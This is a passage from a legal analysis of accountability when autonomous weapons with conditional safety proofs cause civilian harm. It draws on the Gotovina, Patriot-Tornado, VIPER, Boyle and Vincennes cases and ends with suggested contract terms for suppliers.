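|---|---|---|
| Konings, an artillery expert | 155 mm shell from 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range from internal causes, plus 18–60 m for each outside factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery | 130 mm gun from 26 km | 70–75 m in range |
| Leslie, a UN officer with artillery experience | 130 mm guns and rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 m is acceptable |
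| Trial judges | All weapons, all four towns | 200 m |

No witness had suggested 200 m, and the trial judges didn't explain how they arrived at it. They also applied it to every town, although the firing distances differed by up to 8 km and they accepted that accuracy falls with distance. The appeals judges unanimously found this to be an error, according to the ICTY's announcement of the judgment.

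The judges disagreed about the consequences. Three of the five held that, without a reliable error figure, they couldn't exclude the possibility that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target, and that some in Knin might have been aimed at moving military vehicles. They overturned Gotovina's convictions. His lawyers had calculated that only 13 of at least 1,205 projectiles landed more than 400 m from a target, according to tportal's *Gotovina defence*. Judge Agius, who dissented, warned that the majority's approach would make it practically impossible to call any attack indiscriminate, SENSE reports.

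### What carries over to a proof

*Martić* shows that judges can infer an attacker's intent from a weapon's known limits and where the attacker used it. The closest equivalent would be a commander launching the drone over a crowded town, knowing that spoofing had made its position estimate almost meaningless.

The Orkan rocket's error at the edge of its range was known to be about a kilometre, but a broken assumption doesn't show that the drone will miss. The proof no longer applies once the drone's position error exceeds 5 m, yet an error of 6 m would take the drone at most 1 m past the boundary. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence from tests or earlier flights of what the drone was likely to do under the actual conditions.

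*Gotovina* is a warning against using a number without establishing where it came from. A proof has the advantage that anyone can follow its calculation from a 5 m error to a braking distance of 86 m, but it assumes the 5 m. If that figure came from test flights without jamming, a court shouldn't use it as the drone's accuracy near a spoofer, just as the trial judges shouldn't have used one figure for guns at different distances.

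Missing evidence helped the defense in this case, because the prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and hadn't supplied detailed evidence about wind and other conditions. If a drone keeps no independent record of its position, a similar lack of evidence could protect a commander who really was reckless.

Neither case settles how accurate a weapon has to be. The appeals judges in *Gotovina* expressly declined to decide whether using weapons with particular error ranges would be lawful. Most of the drone's attacks would also be directed at a specific vehicle, so a single mistaken strike would look more like a failure of precautions than an indiscriminate attack. Sending out fifty drones without knowing where they are would be harder to defend.

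### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

A failure to take precautions isn't by itself a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The relevant crimes are intentionally directing an attack at civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under the statute's general rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

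Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The Rome Statute may be stricter. Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international criminal law, suggests that recklessness may not be enough for the crime of attacking protected buildings because of how the statute words it. The same argument could apply to attacks on civilians, since that crime is worded similarly.

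The dispute matters for a commander who knew that the assumption might be false. In the earlier example of a monitor that compares two position estimates, about four in five alarms were false when spoofing was rare. A commander who launched after such an alarm would know of roughly a 20% chance of spoofing, and a smaller chance that civilians would die as a result. This commander would be far from knowing that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events, but the launch could still be reckless, depending on what lay beyond the boundary and how urgent the attack was.

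The commander who had read about 40 m errors took a much larger risk. If that commander also knew about the village, a court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt might well convict, but one that requires intent might not. If only an empty field had lain past the boundary, recklessness and intent would both be hard to prove.

The commander who skipped the jamming report was careless, and carelessness is not enough for these crimes. National law can go further, and many armies punish dereliction of duty. Some legal systems also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, so a commander who left the report unread for fear of what it contained would be in more trouble than one who forgot to read it.

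The other two commanders can rely on mistake of fact. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake excuses a person only if it removes the state of mind the crime requires. Both believed the drone would attack enemy vehicles inside its area, so neither intended to attack civilians. The statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, though a court would find an absurd one hard to believe. Some national laws do require the mistake to be reasonable for certain offences.

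Kwik goes further and argues that a decision-maker who didn't know about a risk can't have a guilty mind, even if the risk was technically knowable. This is right for crimes of intent and for recklessness in the usual sense. It doesn't hold for offences of negligence, or for one international rule under which military commanders can be criminally responsible if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. But that rule requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so it rarely applies when everyone made an honest mistake.

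### Does a state need to be at fault?

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence. Additional Protocol I also makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, if the case demands, liable to pay compensation.

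This doesn't make every error a breach, because an obligation can include a standard of care, as Article 57 does with the word "feasible". If the commander and everyone else in the armed forces did what was feasible, the state has complied with the article even though the farmer was killed.

The ban on attacking civilians is more disputed. On a strict reading, a state breaches it whenever its forces direct an attack at somebody who is a civilian, however reasonable the mistake. On a second reading, the state does not breach it if its forces reasonably believed the target was military. The strict reading gives victims a better claim to compensation, but the second is closer to how the treaty describes precautions. Many military lawyers would also say that no army could comply with the strict reading.

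Which reading applies decides the outcome when an enemy switches on a new spoofer after launch. The choice matters less when headquarters left the limit out of the manual. The developers and testers knew about the limit, and if they worked for the state, so did the state. It can't easily excuse itself by pointing to a commander whom its own officials failed to inform. A plea of force majeure, an unforeseen event that makes it impossible to comply, would also be weak because jamming is a normal part of war.

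The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how a state can bear responsibility for a strike when no individual is held criminally responsible. American intelligence officials had identified the wrong building, and the bombs killed three people. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew weren't to blame for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for another agency's mistake. The United States still paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, without accepting legal liability to them, and $28 million for the damage to the building.

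Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that states can use autonomous weapons lawfully only if they can foresee the weapons' effects, limit them, and trace them back to the people responsible. A proof with its assumptions written down helps with all three, as long as somebody records whether the assumptions held. Boulanin and colleagues also list how to treat unpredictability, including how to assess it after an incident, among the questions that states still have to answer.

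### The Tornado and the Patriot

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The battery's software used a rule that depended on assumptions, although no proof was involved. If an object had a certain flight profile and didn't answer an electronic identification signal, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

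This rule was safe only if friendly aircraft answered the signal or avoided the flight profile, and the Tornado did neither. The profile was very broad because its designers based it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado matched the profile when it began its descent. Its identification system had a fault, most likely in the power supply.

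The Tornado's crew couldn't have known that the aircraft's identification system had failed, because some power failures didn't trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the system successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. A procedure existed for flying without identification, but a crew could use it only if they knew the system had failed.

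The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

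The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement and that the rules had contributed to the accident. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) says the American investigation also concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had fired in "perceived self-defense", and that it reported no negligence. No prosecution appears to have followed. The recommendations in the British summary concern equipment, planning and procedures, not discipline. They include testing every aircraft's identification system after take-off and making the cockpit warning cover all failures.

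The case is a limited legal precedent because Article 57 protects civilians and the dead were allied aircrew. If the aircraft had been an airliner, lawyers would have asked whether narrower criteria were feasible. The inquiry's view that the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat suggests that narrower ones were feasible. The people who chose or approved the criteria would then have had more to explain than the crew who had a minute to act on them.

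A Patriot system made the same kind of error on 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado incident. According to the incident database that reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), the system misclassified a US Navy aircraft, and the pilot died. By then, the army had at least some notice that its classification rules could fail.

### Does a written assumption protect the user or expose them?

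A commander accused of killing the farmer might argue that the drone's proof was sound and that relying on it was reasonable. This argument has considerable merit, because modern forces depend on a division of labour. Jensen borrows an example from the military law scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot who can't see the target through bad weather has to trust the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. A commander should not have to repeat a proof any more than the pilot should have to repeat the intelligence work.

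The prosecutor could use the same document against the commander. According to its first page, the proof applies only if the position error is at most 5 m. A commander who read this and launched into known spoofing wasn't relying on the proof, because it didn't cover that flight. Since the limit was in writing, the commander had to consider a specific fact, not just a vague worry about jamming.

In practice, the document's legal effect on a commander depends on whether the commander acted on it. A log entry showing that the crew compared two position sources before launch is strong evidence of care, and such an entry is hard to produce without a stated limit to check against. The same limit means that a commander who skipped the jamming report can't claim not to have known what to look for.

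This holds only for assumptions that a user can check. If the list includes "no enemy can falsify two of the three position sensors", a commander has notice of a danger but cannot check whether it is present. The people who approved the drone are then responsible for accepting that risk.

It also matters whether a crew can use the notice. The warning Patriot users received in 1991 was too vague to be much use. A list of 300 assumptions in an appendix might be no better, since a crew would not have time to read it before a launch.

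Armies and suppliers may respond by writing less down. A commander who never hears about a limit is fairly safe from prosecution, so they might keep commanders ignorant to protect them. But that would make the deaths more likely and leave the state more exposed, because its own files would show that officials knew about the limit and didn't pass it on.

### Assessing the weapon again while it is in use

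Kwik's paper is mainly about accidents that nobody could have predicted the first time. In its main example, a hypothetical, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the pattern of a local garment, seen from a particular angle, causes the software to make errors. The army had tested the drones on typical clothing from the region without finding the problem. Several platoons see such an error, and each takes it for an isolated accident.

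Existing rules for repeating a legal review mostly apply when the weapon or its environment changes, but here people have only learned something about the weapon that was already true. Kwik therefore proposes two kinds of repeated assessment. Lawyers would treat every approval as provisional and revise it as operational data came in. Commanders would monitor harm to civilians, share reports with other units and headquarters, and change how they use the weapon without waiting for the lawyers.

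Units need to share reports because a single unit usually sees too little to recognize a problem. Suppose the braking drone normally exceeds its 5 m limit on one flight in 200. A platoon that makes 20 flights has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once, so one case is weak evidence of a fault. If eight of ten such platoons each report a case, the chance of seeing at least eight cases in 200 flights at the normal rate is about one in 100,000. A platoon commander could reasonably have dismissed a single case, but a headquarters that received all eight reports should have known that something was wrong.

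Kwik also considers how commanders should respond before anyone knows the cause of a failure. In the clothing example, a commander could reasonably stop using the drones, use them only where reconnaissance has found no local civilians, or keep them for defence in places without such civilians. It would be unreasonable to continue after checking only that nobody is wearing distinctive clothes, because at that stage it is only a guess that the clothes are the cause. Similarly, a commander whose drones keep crossing the boundary shouldn't assume that spoofing is the cause and keep using them wherever no jamming is reported, because the brakes might be failing.

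Kwik accepts several objections. The proposal isn't binding law, at least on a narrow reading, because Article 36 doesn't mention the years after a weapon enters service, though the duty of constant care might support it. It is also expensive, since tracking civilian harm after every attack takes aircraft and analysts away from other work, and smaller states may not be able to afford it. Armies already have procedures for learning from attacks, but the paper cites research showing that American assessments are often slow and incomplete and rarely consider civilians. A formal re-review would probably have taken longer than the month in the example.

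Critics could also object that provisional approval, "lawful as far as we know", avoids the determination that Article 36 requires and leaves faults to be discovered when they harm civilians. Kwik replies that reviewers can only judge expected use on the information available at the time. That is true of any review, but with limited information it is more important to confine the first deployments to places where an unexpected fault would do little harm.

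The proposal also gives armies a reason not to monitor. According to Kwik, without this monitoring nobody can call a commander's inaction unreasonable, because the risk isn't yet foreseeable. An army that collects no reports would therefore protect its commanders from blame. The duty of constant care is probably the best answer, since an army that chooses not to look for civilian deaths is hardly taking constant care. But no court seems to have decided how hard an army must look, which may be the most important open question for a weapon with a conditional proof.

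Repeated assessment would be somewhat easier for such weapons than in Kwik's example, because the written assumptions show what to measure. Headquarters could compare the drones' records with the proof's limits every week, but those records would cover only the listed assumptions. It would still need civilian harm reports to find the assumptions nobody had thought of.

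## What does a supplier answer for when it calls a system proved?

Commanders and legal reviewers mostly depend on the supplier to tell them what a proof covers. If the supplier overstates what it covers, the buyer didn't get what it paid for, and the weapon may later kill someone it shouldn't have. The buyer's loss and the death lead to separate legal claims with different rules. No court seems to have decided either kind of claim about a neural network. The closest anyone has come to a ruling on the meaning of "proof" was a 1991 British lawsuit over a microprocessor.

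### The VIPER dispute

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for systems whose failure could kill people. VIPER's three designers, John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, wanted to prove that its circuits met their specification. No other processor on the market had such a proof. *Knowing Machines* (1996), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, gives the fullest account of what followed.

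A direct proof was too hard with the methods of the time, so they described the chip at four levels of detail. Level A specified what each instruction should do, B added the steps for carrying it out, C showed the main components, and D described the individual logic gates. They planned to connect A to D by a chain of smaller proofs.

At the end of 1986, the team reported in a paper that it had used formal methods to prove that the gates conformed to the specification. The team also made clear that part of the chain was unfinished, but marketing had already begun. Charter Technologies, a small English firm, signed a contract with the ministry in 1988 to sell VIPER's software tools, and also bought a licence for a prototyping system. The technical press reported that mathematicians had proved the chip free of design faults. In April 1988, a minister expected critical defence equipment to use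 the chip from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

RSRE had meanwhile paid the University of Cambridge to check the higher levels by computer. Cullyer's pencil-and-paper proof from A to B had taken three weeks. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, needed six months of work to set up a computer-checked version, which ran to more than a million steps. She then tried to extend it to C but stopped in May 1988, partly because much work remained and it was of little research interest. The table shows how much of the chain was complete by 1989.

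| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From the designers' intentions to A | None possible by proof alone |
| From A to B | Complete computer-checked proof |
| From A to C | Partial proof of more than 7 million steps |
| From C to D | Simulation and case-by-case checks |
| From D to the physical chip | None possible by proof alone |

Cohn worried that words like "proof" and "verification" could give people a false sense of security. The first and last rows did not surprise the designers, who had arranged for two companies to make the chip by different processes so that the versions could check each other. The missing links in the middle were more embarrassing. NASA commissioned an American firm to review the work, and Brock and Hunt (1990), in *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, concluded that the formal verification was incomplete. They accepted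 only the link from A to B as a formal proof, and noted that the simulations used a translation of the design into another language and that nobody had proved the translation correct. Their firm was developing a rival processor, but Cullyer read a draft and repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin.

VIPER was selling badly. By January 1991, only one defence project and a system for Australian railway crossings had adopted it. That month, Charter took the ministry to the High Court. One of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling it proved. The ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, and the suit was over by early June, so no court ruled on whether VIPER had a proof or on what the word means.

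While the case was pending, an MP asked the ministry to accept full responsibility for any deaths caused by errors in VIPER's design. The minister replied that any such question would depend on "the relevant legal considerations" (Hansard, 1991). He acknowledged a debate among theoreticians about whether VIPER was "proved", but called it the best processor available for such work and said that nobody had found an error in the design. He added that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it.

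It is hard to say who would have won. Under English law, a buyer misled by a false statement of fact can usually claim damages, unless whoever made the statement had reasonable grounds to believe it. The ministry's researchers knew that the chain was incomplete, which would have helped Charter, but their paper disclosed this before Charter signed its 1988 contract. Charter would also have had to show that the claim of proof caused its losses, and MacKenzie gives other reasons for the poor sales, such as the chip's low speed and customers' attachment to processors they already knew.

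The ministry might still have been liable even though no error was known. A buyer who pays extra for a proof can lose money if the proof is missing, even if the product works. The same could apply to a drone sold as "formally verified" when the supplier verified a different version of its network.

### Which kind of proof?

Under the strictest definition, a formal proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanical rule. VIPER's proof was clearly incomplete by this definition. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended VIPER after the lawsuit by arguing that most of mathematics would fail the same test. Mathematicians usually publish shorter arguments and rely on colleagues to find the mistakes.

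In April 1991, three months after Charter sued, the ministry issued an interim standard for safety-critical software that gave the two kinds of argument different names. A "formal proof" met the strict definition, while a "rigorous argument" was about as detailed as one in a scientific journal. In its guidance, the ministry described a rigorous argument as "no substitute" for a formal proof.

A contract for a neural network would need a similar distinction, because many verifiers report that a property holds without producing a proof the buyer can check.

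MacKenzie expected later lawsuits to concern the rules of logic, such as the rule that anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. A lawsuit about a weapon seems more likely to be about something more ordinary, such as which file the supplier verified or whether it mentioned jamming.

### The American contractor defence

Charter wanted compensation for lost money. In the United States, people injured by military equipment can sue its maker under state law, but the maker may have a special defence, which comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash during a training exercise in 1983. The government's contract required the helicopter's escape hatch to open outward, but Boyle's father argued that it should have opened inward. A jury found for the family.

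The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

The justices reasoned that nobody can sue the government for its discretionary choice of a helicopter design, and that making the supplier pay for following that choice would interfere with the government's discretion. They sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeals court had decided facts that belonged to the jury.

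The US Supreme Court emphasised the limits of this defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, who worked there. The court let the suit proceed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision. It also repeated that suppliers generally have no defence if the specifications did not address the alleged defect. It used an example from *Boyle*, in which the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction. The maker can add a safety feature required by state law without breaking the contract, so it has no defence if it leaves the feature out.

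### Applying the defence to a conditional proof

Neither decision involved a mathematical proof, so the following is analysis, not settled law. Suppose an American training exercise includes spoofing that shifts the braking drone's measured position by 40 m. The drone crosses its boundary and kills a soldier, whose family sues the supplier.

If the army's specification required only that the drone stay inside its area, and the supplier chose to assume a position error of at most 5 m, the case resembles the air conditioner, because the army specified a result and the supplier decided how to achieve it. If army officials considered the 5 m limit and approved it, the family is challenging the army's own choice, and the supplier's position is much stronger. The case is harder if the limit appeared on page 212 of a report that officials signed without discussing the figure. Minutes of a meeting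 about it might therefore help a supplier more than the proof would.

Even if the supplier writes the assumption into the specification, the family can argue that the specification is defective because it omits what the drone should do when the assumption fails. Suppose the requirement is, "The drone shall stay inside its area whenever the position error is at most 5 m." A drone that crosses the boundary when the error is 40 m still complies, which appears to meet the second condition, but the requirement doesn't cover errors above 5 m. To rely on the defence with any confidence, the supplier needs a specification that covers both cases, for example by requiring the drone to land if two position sources disagree.

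The second condition is harder to meet when the installed program differs from the verified network. Contractors have to show that their product conformed to the specification, as Judge Wilkinson wrote in a 1989 appeals decision. If the specification names the verified file and the drone carries an 8-bit conversion of it, the drone doesn't conform to the specification, read literally. If the specification only requires a minimum test accuracy, the converted network may well conform, even though the proof doesn't cover it.

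*Boyle* concerns defects in design, but a bug introduced by a converter is more like a badly made part, because nobody chose or approved it. The supplier might reply that the army approved the converter and its settings. That reply would be more convincing if the army had also approved the final file, since the same converter can produce different networks from different sample images.

The third condition gives suppliers a strong reason to disclose known gaps. The army knows that spoofing exists, but it may not know that the proof assumes there is none. A supplier who knows about this assumption should tell the army, and a general warning that "performance may vary" probably wouldn't be enough. The condition's weakness is that it covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. A supplier who never tests the drone against spoofing has less to disclose than one who tests it and finds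 a problem.

The defence also doesn't protect a supplier from the government itself. If a contract requires a verified program and the supplier delivers an unverified one, the government can sue for breach of contract. If the supplier knew its invoice was false, the government can recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act.

### The makers of Aegis

The rules may be different when a weapon kills people in combat. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. All 290 people on board died. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence, and several companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air-defence system, alleging design defects.

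In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the plaintiffs lost their claims against both the government and the weapon's makers. American law keeps the government immune from claims that arise from combat in wartime, and the Ninth Circuit held that this included the undeclared hostilities in the Gulf. The court reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they fire at, even those they mistake for an enemy, and that allowing suits against the makers would bring back the duty Congress had excluded.

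This protected the companies more broadly than *Boyle* would have. They didn't have to show that Aegis conformed to precise specifications or that they had warned the navy about anything, and the court never decided whether the design had contributed to the mistake. According to its pleading at the International Court of Justice, the United States announced that it would compensate the families. It paid them $61.8 million under a 1996 settlement.

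One reason for the immunity is that soldiers shouldn't have to worry about lawsuits in the middle of a battle. That reason applies less well to an engineer who designed a display in an office years earlier. A better argument for protecting the companies is that a jury would have to examine the crew's decisions as well as the equipment.

It's unclear how much of *Koohi* survives *Hencely*. The US Supreme Court held that the combat immunity doesn't itself cover contractors, and that any similar protection would apply only to conduct that can fairly be called the military's own. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the ruling overrides the broader tests used by some appeals courts, but its two examples don't include the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Koohi*. The *Vincennes* crew decided to fire, so the makers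 of Aegis could still argue that the attack was the military's own act. That argument is weaker for a drone that selects a farmer's truck by itself because of a flaw the army never knew about. Even if the farmer's family could sue, they might need classified records to show what went wrong, and the government can sometimes keep such records out of court.

### Product liability in Europe

European Union law starts out much more favourable to victims. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for deaths and injuries caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it counts software as a product. It excludes nuclear accidents and free software supplied outside a business but has no general exemption for military products, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for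 military purposes.

The directive has no close equivalent of the *Boyle* defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but a specification in a defence contract probably isn't a legal requirement in that sense.

A product is defective under the directive if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presents it. Advertising a drone as "proved safe" could therefore make a claim against the manufacturer easier. A clear list of limits might help the manufacturer, although a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after delivery from software updates under their control.

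All this may be of little use to the farmer's family. If the farmer died outside the EU, a European court might have to apply the law of another country. It's also unclear how much safety a bystander is entitled to expect from a weapon in a war, and no court appears to have decided that under the directive.

### What a contract could require

Liability law leaves so much open that buyers have good reason to settle these questions in the contract. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that British companies have no duty to ensure that their products comply with the law of war. They want the Ministry of Defence to set detailed expectations before companies spend money on systems the armed forces can't lawfully use. A dispute over the Ajax armoured vehicle shows how much can depend on the contract's wording. According to the UK Defence Journal's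 *UK says General Dynamics currently not in breach on Ajax*, an official told MPs after renewed safety concerns that the manufacturer was not in breach at that stage and that an investigation might give the ministry "rights under the contract".

The terms suggested here are this report's own and don't come from an existing contract. The most useful would be a list, in the specification itself, of the proof's assumptions, the evidence for each, and what the weapon must do if one fails. A buyer who accepts the phrase "formally verified software" without such a list may find later that the supplier promised very little.

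A second term would require the supplier to record exactly what it verified. The record could be the one-page list suggested earlier, which starts with the hash of the final file, plus the verifier's version and settings. If the verifier can produce a proof that a separate program can check, the supplier should deliver that too. Ordinary contracts already cover changes to a product. The Ministry of Defence's *The supply of VIS Operational Upgrade*, for example, has a section on changes to the specification. A similar section could require the supplier to repeat the proof after every software update, or to state in writing that the old proof no longer applies.

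The third term would be a duty to report new gaps for as long as the weapon is in service. It should cover failed tests, bugs in the verifier, and problems that other customers find. Both the supplier and the armed forces must have this duty, because the armed forces will often be the first to see a position error of 40 m. The VIPER team learned of the coming American criticism in September 1989, when Charter's managing director happened to meet Cullyer at a seminar.

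A reporting duty could discourage suppliers from looking for problems if every report led to a penalty. The contract could set lower penalties for gaps they report promptly and much higher ones for gaps they conceal. It could also require specific tests, such as flights under spoofing, so that a supplier can't avoid the duty by not looking for gaps.
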